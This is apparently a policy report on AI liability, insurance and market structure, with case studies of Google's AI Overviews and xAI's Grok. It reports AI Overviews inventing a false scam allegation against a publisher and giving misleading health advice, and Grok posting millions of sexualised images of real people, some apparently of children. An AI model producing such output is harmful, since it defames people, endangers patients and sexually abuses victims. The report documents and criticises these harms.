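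The problem may also affect which firms do dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied workplace hazards that cause disease only many years later. A large firm can avoid claims by handing the dangerous task to a separate small firm, which may have closed by the time a worker falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed how many small firms entered different sectors of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later account of this research, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors.

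That evidence shows where firms were founded, not how many workers fell ill, and small firms have other reasons to enter an industry. The same caution applies to AI. A model maker could try to avoid liability by leaving the riskiest uses of its model to app companies with few assets. But small companies rent models mainly because they cannot afford to train them, so the market would probably look much the same if nobody were trying to avoid liability.

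### Liability insurance as a partial remedy

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If a firm with 5 million in assets bought full cover for a harm of 100 million, 95% of its premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Lawmakers can require such a firm to insure, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines when that would help.

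Whether compulsory insurance leads small firms to take precautions depends mainly on whether the insurer can see how careful each firm is. Suppose the law requires full cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. If the premium is 5 million without the precaution and 1 million with it, the precaution now saves a small firm 4 million, the same as it saves a large one. Even a requirement to insure for 50 million would be enough here, since the precaution would still reduce the premium by 2 million.

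If the insurer cannot see whether a firm has taken the precaution, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. For cover of 50 million, the small firm might pay 2.5 million and have 2.5 million left to lose. The precaution would then save it only 0.1 million, half as much as with no insurance, so in this case compulsory insurance makes the firm less careful.

Requiring insurance can also shut out firms whose service is worth more than the harm it risks, because they may be unable to afford the premium before they have earned anything. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement may be well below full cover. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of their own assets is cruder still. In the example, a minimum of 25 million would ensure that every remaining firm bought the precaution, but it would also close the ten-person company.

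Insurers may find it hard to judge how careful an AI company is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Records of past losses are of limited use because the technology changes so fast. The report therefore recommends testing each AI system directly and basing premiums partly on the results. This is sensible, but it adds a cost that large customers can bear more easily than small ones.

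Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve environmental outcomes. For AI, Trout expects the largest benefit from insuring a few major developers against catastrophes, because customers and competitors already put some pressure on firms to avoid small product faults. This argument does not depend on small firms being the main danger. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the conclusion.

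Another remedy, considered in Shavell's 1986 article, is to extend liability to a party that has a relationship with the firm, as when an employer is liable for its staff. This works to the extent that the other party has assets and can control the firm's conduct. A model supplier usually has the assets, but it controls only part of the finished product.

### One supplier and many app companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that rents one language model to m competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Only the agencies bear the resulting fines or damage to reputation.

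The game has four steps:

1. The supplier decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the supplier over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. If the supplier trains on n examples, they are worth n^ρ to each firm. The exponent ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 because general training is less useful for a particular task than the firm's own data. A firm's own investment is then

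k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (β · b · A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm has a target, k_m, and makes up whatever the supplier has left undone. The target rises with b, the cost of mistakes that more training could prevent, and falls with λ, the cost of each example. β describes how quickly mistakes decline with training. A is the amount by which the firm's profit responds to its costs:

A = [2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))] · M · q

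M is the size of the market, and q is the firm's output per consumer, which is proportional to 1/(2 + γ(m − 1)). γ (gamma) measures how substitutable the firms' products are, from near 0 for unrelated products to near 1 for almost identical ones.

When γ = 0.5 and β = 1, increasing the number of firms from 2 to 10 raises the bracketed part of A by about 15%, because a firm with more rivals gains more from having lower costs than they do. But each firm's output falls by about 62%, so it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety. Together, these changes reduce A to 44% of its former value. Because the target depends on the square root of A when β = 1, each firm aims for about a third less safety training.

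If the supplier contributes almost nothing, preventable mistakes per use become about 50% more common. The industry spends more than three times as much in total because ten firms now pay for training instead of two, and much of that spending is duplicated across the ten.

The supplier's incentive moves in the opposite direction, because its training improves every customer's product at once. Suppose it charges each firm a fixed subscription and the firms still do some training of their own. Its best choice is

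n = (m · φ · ρ · λ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is the supplier's cost per example and φ (phi) is its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, going from 2 to 10 firms multiplies the value of its training to each firm, n^ρ, by five. With enough customers, the supplier may do so much that they stop investing altogether.

The supplier may still provide less safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, because it pays for the training before it bargains over fees and each firm then keeps part of the gain. The same formula without φ gives the level that would maximise that profit. When φ and ρ are both 0.5, the supplier provides half as much useful safety training as it and the firms would choose together. The firms would be willing to pay for more as a group, but each one negotiates alone. Charging per token makes the shortfall worse because the fee raises the cost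 of every answer, so the firms use the model less.

Tsoy also finds that the competing firms' own targets are higher than the level that would maximise industry profit. This doesn't mean that the firms are too careful, because neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts the harm that mistakes do to consumers.

The model assumes identical firms, a single supplier and mistakes that are not very costly, and it leaves out catastrophic risk. Its formulas suit frequent small errors, such as poor advice about a booking, that decline smoothly with more training data. They cannot be used to predict how much a developer would spend to prevent a rare disaster.

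### When one firm makes the model and sells the product

Tsoy does not model a firm that is both provider and deployer, such as Google, so what follows is an inference from the formulas. Such a firm has nobody to bargain with and keeps the whole gain from its safety training, which is like setting φ to 1. It can also train the model on the kinds of questions its users ask, so less of the effort is wasted. This suggests it would invest more in safety training than a supplier with similar sales through other companies.

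A larger market gives a firm a further incentive to invest in safety. With β = 1, the amount of safety training a firm aims for grows with the square root of its market. A firm with a market 100 times as large would do ten times as much safety training and make one tenth as many preventable mistakes per use, but ten times as many in total. A dominant platform could therefore have the safer product and still cause more harm, so both of the opposing expectations about large firms could be correct.

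The integrated firm also has a reason to spend less on safety. The 15% rise in the example came from competition, and a firm with few close rivals loses fewer customers when its product is unsafe. Google's users can ignore a poor AI Overview and keep using its search engine, so mistakes are less likely to reduce its sales.

### When many products share one model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a fault in a widely used model to a defective part fitted in many cars. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, which strictly means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than several less accurate algorithms would, because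 all its users make the same errors.

Suppose ten products each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.10 = 1, whether the products run on ten unrelated models or share one model that causes every failure.

| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (typical spread around the average) | 0.95 | 3 |
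| Chance of at least one failure | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

With a shared model, more years pass without any failure, but in a bad year every product built on it fails at once. Real products fall somewhere between the two columns because app companies add their own instructions and filters to the model they rent.

Shared failures are worse for a person who wants a second opinion, such as someone who doubts the painkiller dose in one app and checks it in another. If each app gives a wrong answer to 10% of people, both will be wrong for 1% of people if their errors are unrelated, and for 10% if they share all their errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls it a systemic failure when every system fails the same person. It measures outcome homogenisation by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the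 rate expected if errors were unrelated. For two apps that share all their errors, the result is 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

Their experiments only partly support the idea that sharing causes the problem. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems built on the same foundation model did so only sometimes, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Adding a simple final layer to an unchanged model produced more shared failures than retraining the model for each task. A small entrant that only writes instructions for a rented model also leaves it unchanged, so its errors are probably closer to its competitors' errors than if it retrained the model.

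Using different suppliers may reduce the risk of shared failures less than one would hope. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that commercial systems tended to fail on the same cases, and that this pattern mostly persisted as the systems improved. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. If that holds outside the simulation, a market with eight leading developers could have nearly as much correlated risk as one with a single developer.

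These measurements depend on how much agreement one expects from unrelated models. If a question is hard for every model, one should expect some agreement on wrong answers even if the models share nothing. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimated excess agreement could almost disappear when the analyst chose a different baseline.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the dangers of many firms sharing one algorithm are smaller than critics have supposed. It mostly discusses hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use the same algorithm or 90 different ones. This argument does not apply to health advice, where a wrong answer for one user doesn't free up a correct answer for another. The paper also argues for variety on the grounds that several equally good algorithms contain more information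 than one, and that does apply to health advice. But a shared model may well be better than anything ten small companies could build. If it lowered the chance of failure from 10% to 5%, the expected number of failures would halve, though when the model failed, all ten products would fail together.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can make problems easier to find and remove. In the example, ten unrelated models would produce about ten separate faults over ten years, and each company would have to diagnose its own. The shared model would produce about one, which users of all ten products could notice and the supplier could fix for all of them with one repair. This advantage depends on the supplier hearing about the fault and acting on it.

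Shared faults also limit what insurance can do for small firms. An insurer relies on its customers not all claiming in the same year. If each of the ten companies would claim 10 million after a failure, the insurer pays 10 million in an average year in both columns of the table. But with a shared model, it has to pay 100 million at once, one year in ten. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, and it advises insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a provider's failure. A small company could then insure itself against mistakes in its own instructions and filters, but not against a fault in the model it rents.

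## Google's AI Overviews: errors, removals and liability

Google can correct an error in AI Overviews without waiting for another company. But in three well-documented episodes since 2024, users, journalists or the people harmed found the errors first.

### How the summary gets above the search results

When someone enters a search, Google's ranking software finds web pages and sorts them by likely relevance. A generative AI model then summarises some of these results, and Google shows the summary above the usual links. In Germany, according to LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich, Google labels the summary as AI-generated and puts link icons beside parts of the text. Each icon opens a box of web pages relevant to that part.

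Google's AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, partly because people who search for a list of websites may get an AI answer they did not ask for.

Not every search produces a summary, and the same search can produce different summaries seconds apart. An error may therefore disappear before a second person looks for it, even if Google has done nothing.

According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google adds a note to its AI answers that they may include mistakes. Users may not notice this note. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accuses the company of not displaying such warnings prominently enough on medical answers.

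### The launch errors of May 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to users across the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers on social media. According to TechSpot, these included advice to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza to help the cheese stick. The model drew the rock advice from a satirical article and the glue advice from a joke on a discussion forum, and presented both as real advice.

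Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded in a blog post at the end of May, about two weeks after the launch. She wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire as a source, and less use of forum posts that could lead to misleading advice.

Changing which sources the model uses fixes more than blocking a question about rocks, because it also covers jokes that nobody has noticed yet. But outsiders couldn't verify Google's changes or measure their effect. Changing the sources also does little when they are serious but the summary leaves out something important, as happened with liver tests.

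### The Guardian's health investigation of January 2026

In early January 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving people misleading health advice. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and could increase a patient's risk of death. The newspaper also found errors in summaries about liver tests and women's cancer tests.

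A liver blood test measures several substances, each with a normal range. The AI Overview listed many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Someone with serious liver disease could therefore conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

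Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it. This does not fully answer the Guardian's experts, because a range that is correct for one group of patients can mislead someone in another. A summary can therefore match its source and still be dangerous. However, the experts were warning about what could happen, and under the OECD's definitions such an error is a hazard until it harms someone.

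On 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two searches, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Google acted quickly, within about ten days of the first report. But the newspaper still got AI summaries when it searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the common abbreviation for liver function tests. Several hours after the Guardian published this, the news site TechCrunch found that those searches no longer produced summaries either, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

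Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* notes that Google removed summaries for the specific phrases that others had flagged but kept them for health searches in general. People can ask about a liver test in hundreds of ways, so blocking two phrases protects only the people who use those words. Summaries for abbreviated versions of the queries disappeared only after the Guardian published a second article. Outsiders can't tell whether Google then adopted a wider rule covering all questions about liver ranges or only added two more phrases to a list.

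A Google spokesperson told The Independent that the company does not comment on individual removals within Search, and that it works on "broad improvements" where summaries miss some context. Google left up other summaries covered by the investigation, including some about cancer and mental health, because it said they linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice.

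The liver searches also still offered AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The removal therefore stopped people from getting an AI answer they hadn't asked for, but anyone who wanted one could get it with one click. That is an improvement, since people who choose AI Mode at least know they are consulting an AI.

Instead of making only narrow removals, Google could have suspended summaries for a whole type of health question, such as normal ranges for laboratory tests, while its clinicians checked them. Users would have lost little, because the ordinary search results would have stayed on the page. There is a stronger case against turning off all health summaries, because Google says the vast majority are accurate and users would lose many useful answers.

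### The Munich injunction

In the same month, Google showed a false AI Overview about a German publisher. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"). On 20 January 2026, the summary for that search began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to other companies and to "subscription traps", in which customers sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. A search six days later produced a similar text.

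The publisher had no connection with those companies, and none of the linked pages claimed that it did. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher. In 2024 the model had repeated other people's jokes, but here it generated the false claim itself.

The court's judgment records what happened when the publisher complained:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The publisher and a subsidiary send a lawyer's letter, also by email. Google replies that it cannot process complaints at that email address and points to an online form, which they then use |
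| 10 February | The same search still produces a similar text |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 23 April | The court hears the case |
| 28 May | The court grants most of the injunction |

The summaries changed before the judgment, and newer versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the publisher no longer needed an injunction because a revision through machine learning had removed the false text. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for repeating the claims, and nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not produce them again.

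### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own statement

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) observes that the falsehood was fairly ordinary, but the court's theory of liability was unusual. German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm that other people's web pages cause. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search company need act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Otherwise it would have to check the whole web in advance, which is practically impossible. Google argued that the same rule protected AI Overviews.

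The Munich court held Google directly responsible instead. The summary answered the question in its own words, under headings that the linked pages did not use, and ended with advice for customers. Above all, it contained claims that none of those pages made. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. Google could also check a summary against the linked pages without contacting their owners. The court saw no danger to search engines in holding Google liable for AI Overviews, because people can still search the web well without them.

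The court was also concerned about leaving victims without a remedy. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had not made the false claim. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* calls this the most consequential part of the judgment. It is also the hardest part for Google to get around, because changing the wording or layout of its summaries would not give victims a remedy.

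Google's main defence was that users can check the sources. It argued that sensible users see from the links that the information comes from other websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, where the newspaper is liable for a false statement even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. The court also pointed out that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

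The court gave Google little protection on free speech grounds. Some of the statements counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but they were based on a connection that did not exist. The court also gave them less weight than it would give a human critic's view, because an algorithm produced them and they expressed no person's conviction.

### How far the ruling reaches

The injunction covers specific statements about two companies, and each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Another business with the same problem must bring its own case, so the legal remedy is about as piecemeal as the removal of the liver summaries. Such an injunction requires no proof that Google was at fault and awards the publisher no damages. A patient harmed by a wrong normal range for a liver test would need a different kind of claim, perhaps under the EU's product liability rules.

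The court also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains. It didn't need to decide this because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's form. If higher courts require a complaint first, the ruling will help people who discover an error and pursue it much more than people who never learn that a summary was wrong.

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews present web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google does not explain in its statement how it distinguishes the two. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and the case tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026)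 lists the injunction as in force.

A second court has since adopted the reasoning of the Munich judgment. On 28 August 2026, a doctor in Germany learned that Google's AI Mode was attributing another former professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google that day, and Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. On 24 September, the regional court in Aachen prohibited the statements (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The court observed that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its AI, it would have found that the statements were false.

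Other claimants have had less success. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the summary in question was not false. Shortly after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court found that AI search results about imitation perfumes did not infringe trademarks (kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*). German courts seem most willing to act when a summary makes a provably false and damaging claim about an identifiable person or company.

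The Munich court's reasoning could affect smaller firms more severely than Google. Like Google, the ten-person company with the health app offers the public an AI that answers in its own words. But the court held Google responsible partly because Google can influence its algorithms, and the company cannot influence those of the model it rents. A court could still hold the company liable so that the victim has a remedy, or it could hold the model's maker liable instead.

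Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could switch off AI Overviews in Germany and keep its search engine running. Chatbot companies like OpenAI lack that option because generated answers are their product.

### How often the summaries are wrong

One test offers some evidence on whether users can check the sources. The AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for The New York Times in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model produced them, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. Each round used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. Software entered each question into Google and recorded the summary and its links. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess whether the answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to assess whether the linked sources supported it.

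Accuracy rose from 85% in the first round to 91% in the second, which used a newer model. But correct answers became harder to verify, because the share that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. About 54 of every 100 summaries were both correct and fully supported in the first round, compared with only about 40 in the second.

This weakens Google's defence in the Munich case, though perhaps less than it seems from the 56%. Oumi counted a summary as fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it, so a single unsupported detail failed an otherwise good answer. It also checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the same page. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims in the newer summaries, which means a user who followed the links still could not confirm a third of them.

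Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people actually search for. The second objection is a good one, because OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than average. One question was which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, which few Google users need to know. The AI Overview gave the wrong river.

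The complaint about wrong answers in the test matters less. Google prefers a corrected version that keeps about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

The method has other weaknesses. Oumi left out searches for which it could not obtain both a summary and readable sources, so its percentages rest on fewer than 4,326 answers. People checked only a small sample of the AI judges' decisions, including 25 accurate summaries. Oumi also sells tools for building AI models like the one it used. The study did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, which can also be wrong.

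### From an error rate to errors an hour

Press reports turned the 9% error rate into very different totals. The headlines Oumi lists range from thousands of wrong answers a day to millions an hour. Google reports more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an AI Overview and 9% of those overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million errors an hour.

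But many searches show no summary. Similarweb found one on nearly four in ten US searches, and the worldwide share may be lower.

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | AI Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every search | 571 million | 51 million |
| 40%, roughly the US share | 228 million | 21 million |
| 20%, half the US share | 114 million | 10 million |

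Correcting for this removes more than half of the errors but still leaves 10 to 20 million an hour. The 9% error rate is a much bigger source of uncertainty. If ordinary searches are easier than SimpleQA questions and only 1% of their summaries are wrong, the total falls to between one and two million an hour. Many of those errors would be trivial. No outsider has measured the error rate on a representative sample of real searches, but Google has the data to do so.

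### What outsiders could see

In May 2024, users posted screenshots of absurd answers from AI Overviews. These errors spread because they were funny, and a slightly wrong medication dose would have attracted much less attention. The screenshots also didn't show how many other people got the same answer. Because the summaries vary, someone who repeated a search and got a sensible answer couldn't tell whether Google had fixed the error or the first user had faked the screenshot.

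In January 2026, the Guardian's reporters could see that two summaries had disappeared because they knew exactly what to search for. But they could not see how many people had read the liver test ranges in them, when Google removed the summaries, or which other search phrases it had blocked. Google also did not publish its clinicians' review, which could have helped the ten-person company, because the model it rents may give its users the same ranges.

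The Munich case left a much fuller record because both sides had to submit evidence. The judgment includes the dates of the complaints, Google's replies and parts of the false text. But it gives no detail of the "revision through machine learning" that Google said had removed the text, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Google corrected one answer or fixed the fault that caused it.

Researchers who try to measure the errors themselves face obstacles too. Google blocks automated searches, so Oumi had to use software that disguised its program as an ordinary user. Oumi also could not know exactly what material Google gives the model for each summary.

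Unlike most users, the publisher and the doctor knew the statements were false because the statements were about them. A patient who reads a misleading normal range for a liver test has no reason to doubt it and is unlikely to complain.

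## Sexualised images of real people: Grok on X and the small "nudify" apps

A woman who sees a fake nude picture of herself knows at once that it is fake, unlike a patient misled by an AI Overview. Her problem is that someone else made it, often with a product she has never used. This makes her an outsider in Trout's sense, and market pressure does little to protect her.

In early 2026, the chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X. Many small firms were already selling such images to a smaller audience through "nudify" apps and sites, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image.

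The harm can be severe. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which includes real photos as well as fakes, and found distress, isolation and social rupture (cited in Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). In a survey by the child-safety group Thorn, cited by the Online Journalism Awards, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes.

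### A young company on an established platform

Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok in 2023 and built it into X in December 2024. xAI owned X by January 2026 and has since become part of Musk's SpaceX. Grok is therefore a mixed case, because an AI-first company about three years old made the model and an established platform supplied the audience.

Grok's safety team seems to have been the size of a startup's. It had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in press reports and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

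Grok has a public account on X. When users address it in a reply, it answers in the same thread, where anyone can read the exchange. Someone who uses a separate nudify app makes the image in private and then has to publish it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues point out that on X, making the image and publishing it became a single act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | xAI lets Grok edit images on X |
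| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 5 January 2026 | The research group AI Forensics publishes a first count; the UK regulator Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January (US time) | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X restricts images of real people in revealing clothing for all users of Grok's X account |
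| 22 January | The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate publish estimates |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Concern for its reputation did not make X act in the first days. On 6 January, its head of product posted that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How many images Grok posted

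Two organisations separately estimated the total by multiplying the number of images Grok had posted by the share that looked sexual among the images each had examined. The methods below come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the New York Times article that reported both results, and from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

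| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |
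| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million, including some 23,000 that appear to show children |

In the nine days before the surge, Grok had posted only 311,762 images of any kind, about a fourteenth as many.

The two shares differ partly because the Times counted only women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these percentages gives about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's figure.

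The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture could put it outside that range. The counts are also based on what an image shows, not on whether anyone consented to it, so some of the three million may show people who asked for the picture or people who don't exist.

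Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok's replies were public. An analytics firm that collects posts on X supplied the Times's total, and anyone who could gather a fair sample of posts could estimate the share. AI Forensics had a first result five days after the surge began. Nobody outside Google has produced comparable estimates for AI Overviews.

Public posting also made the abuse worse, since strangers could see each picture as soon as Grok made it. Researchers, meanwhile, could not count on keeping their access. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, on sexual images made by other AI tools.

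### What still worked after the restrictions

Limiting the feature to paying users greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, but people could still pay to make abusive images. After the stricter limits of 14 January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still showed them in some other revealing clothes.

The new rule didn't cover Grok's own website and app, where users could still make sexual content in private. It also didn't remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. To fully roll back a feature that publishes its output, someone has to switch it off and also find and delete what it published.

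Victims who reported images to X had little reason to expect it to act. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual content on X. In three weeks, X removed none of the content reported as abuse, but it quickly removed content reported as copyright infringement.

Fontana and colleagues' study provides the best evidence on how well the January restrictions worked. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million public Grok conversations and picked out the 51,477 in which Grok produced an image. An AI model compared each request with the resulting picture, and people then checked its judgements. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, which the human checks reduced to about 1,500, or 3% of those the model could analyse. Most targets appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

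This 3% isn't directly comparable with the 41% and 65% from January, because it covers only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. The fall is still very large. The sample, which misses part of Grok's activity, contains about 40 such conversations a day, compared with a January estimate of 190 images a minute. X had reduced the problem, but the images kept appearing throughout the five weeks.

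Grok's separate services also became stricter. In April, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, found that Grok's iPhone and Android apps refused to undress women in uploaded photos. In June, however, Wired magazine found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the images may predate the restrictions, so the finding is better evidence of poor removal than of continued production.

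The April tests also included a small chat app by a developer in Tokyo that sent its users' pictures to xAI's model. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports that this app produced the kind of image that Grok's own app refused. The developer said he had "no idea" the model could do this, and tightened his app's filters once he heard. So the safeguards in xAI's own app did not protect people from another app that used the same model. A careful small company can miss this kind of risk, because it has to find out for itself which protections come with the model and which it must add.

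### How large the market in small apps is

People use nudify apps in private, so nobody can count the images the apps produce. Researchers instead count apps, visits and downloads. The Tech Transparency Project searched the Apple and Google app stores, installed the apps it found, and tested whether each one would undress fictional women in AI-generated pictures.

| Tech Transparency Project report | How it searched | Apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue |
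|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Nudify-related searches and a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | Top ten results for seven terms | 20 on Google Play, 18 on Apple's store | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | Top fifteen results for fourteen terms | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

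Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* found 64 different apps in January, counting the 38 that were in both stores once. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) added broad search terms for photo and video editing, which bring up popular general-purpose apps, so the table doesn't show that the market grew elevenfold between April and October. The download and revenue figures cover every use of an app, from harmless face swaps to the abuse of a classmate, so the $3.9 billion is not a measure of income from fake nudes.

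Many general-purpose apps can still make such images. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could do so, according to the news site Indicator. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. Many of the developers may not have meant to sell a nudify tool, and several whom the Tech Transparency Project contacted said they had fixed the fault.

In November 2026, researchers exposed a network of more than 400 nudify apps and websites that looked like harmless tools until someone installed them. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the researchers traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong.

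Website traffic is a cleaner measure of demand, because people visit these sites for this one purpose. Indicator found that ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million combined visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One site had 1.98 million.

### Removals and returns

Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps but removed them mostly after outsiders flagged them. In January, Google removed 31 of the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list, and Apple removed 27 by the group's count or 28 by Apple's. In April, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. The two companies removed 43 more that Indicator had flagged by June. In November, Apple removed 19 apps from the disguised network, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

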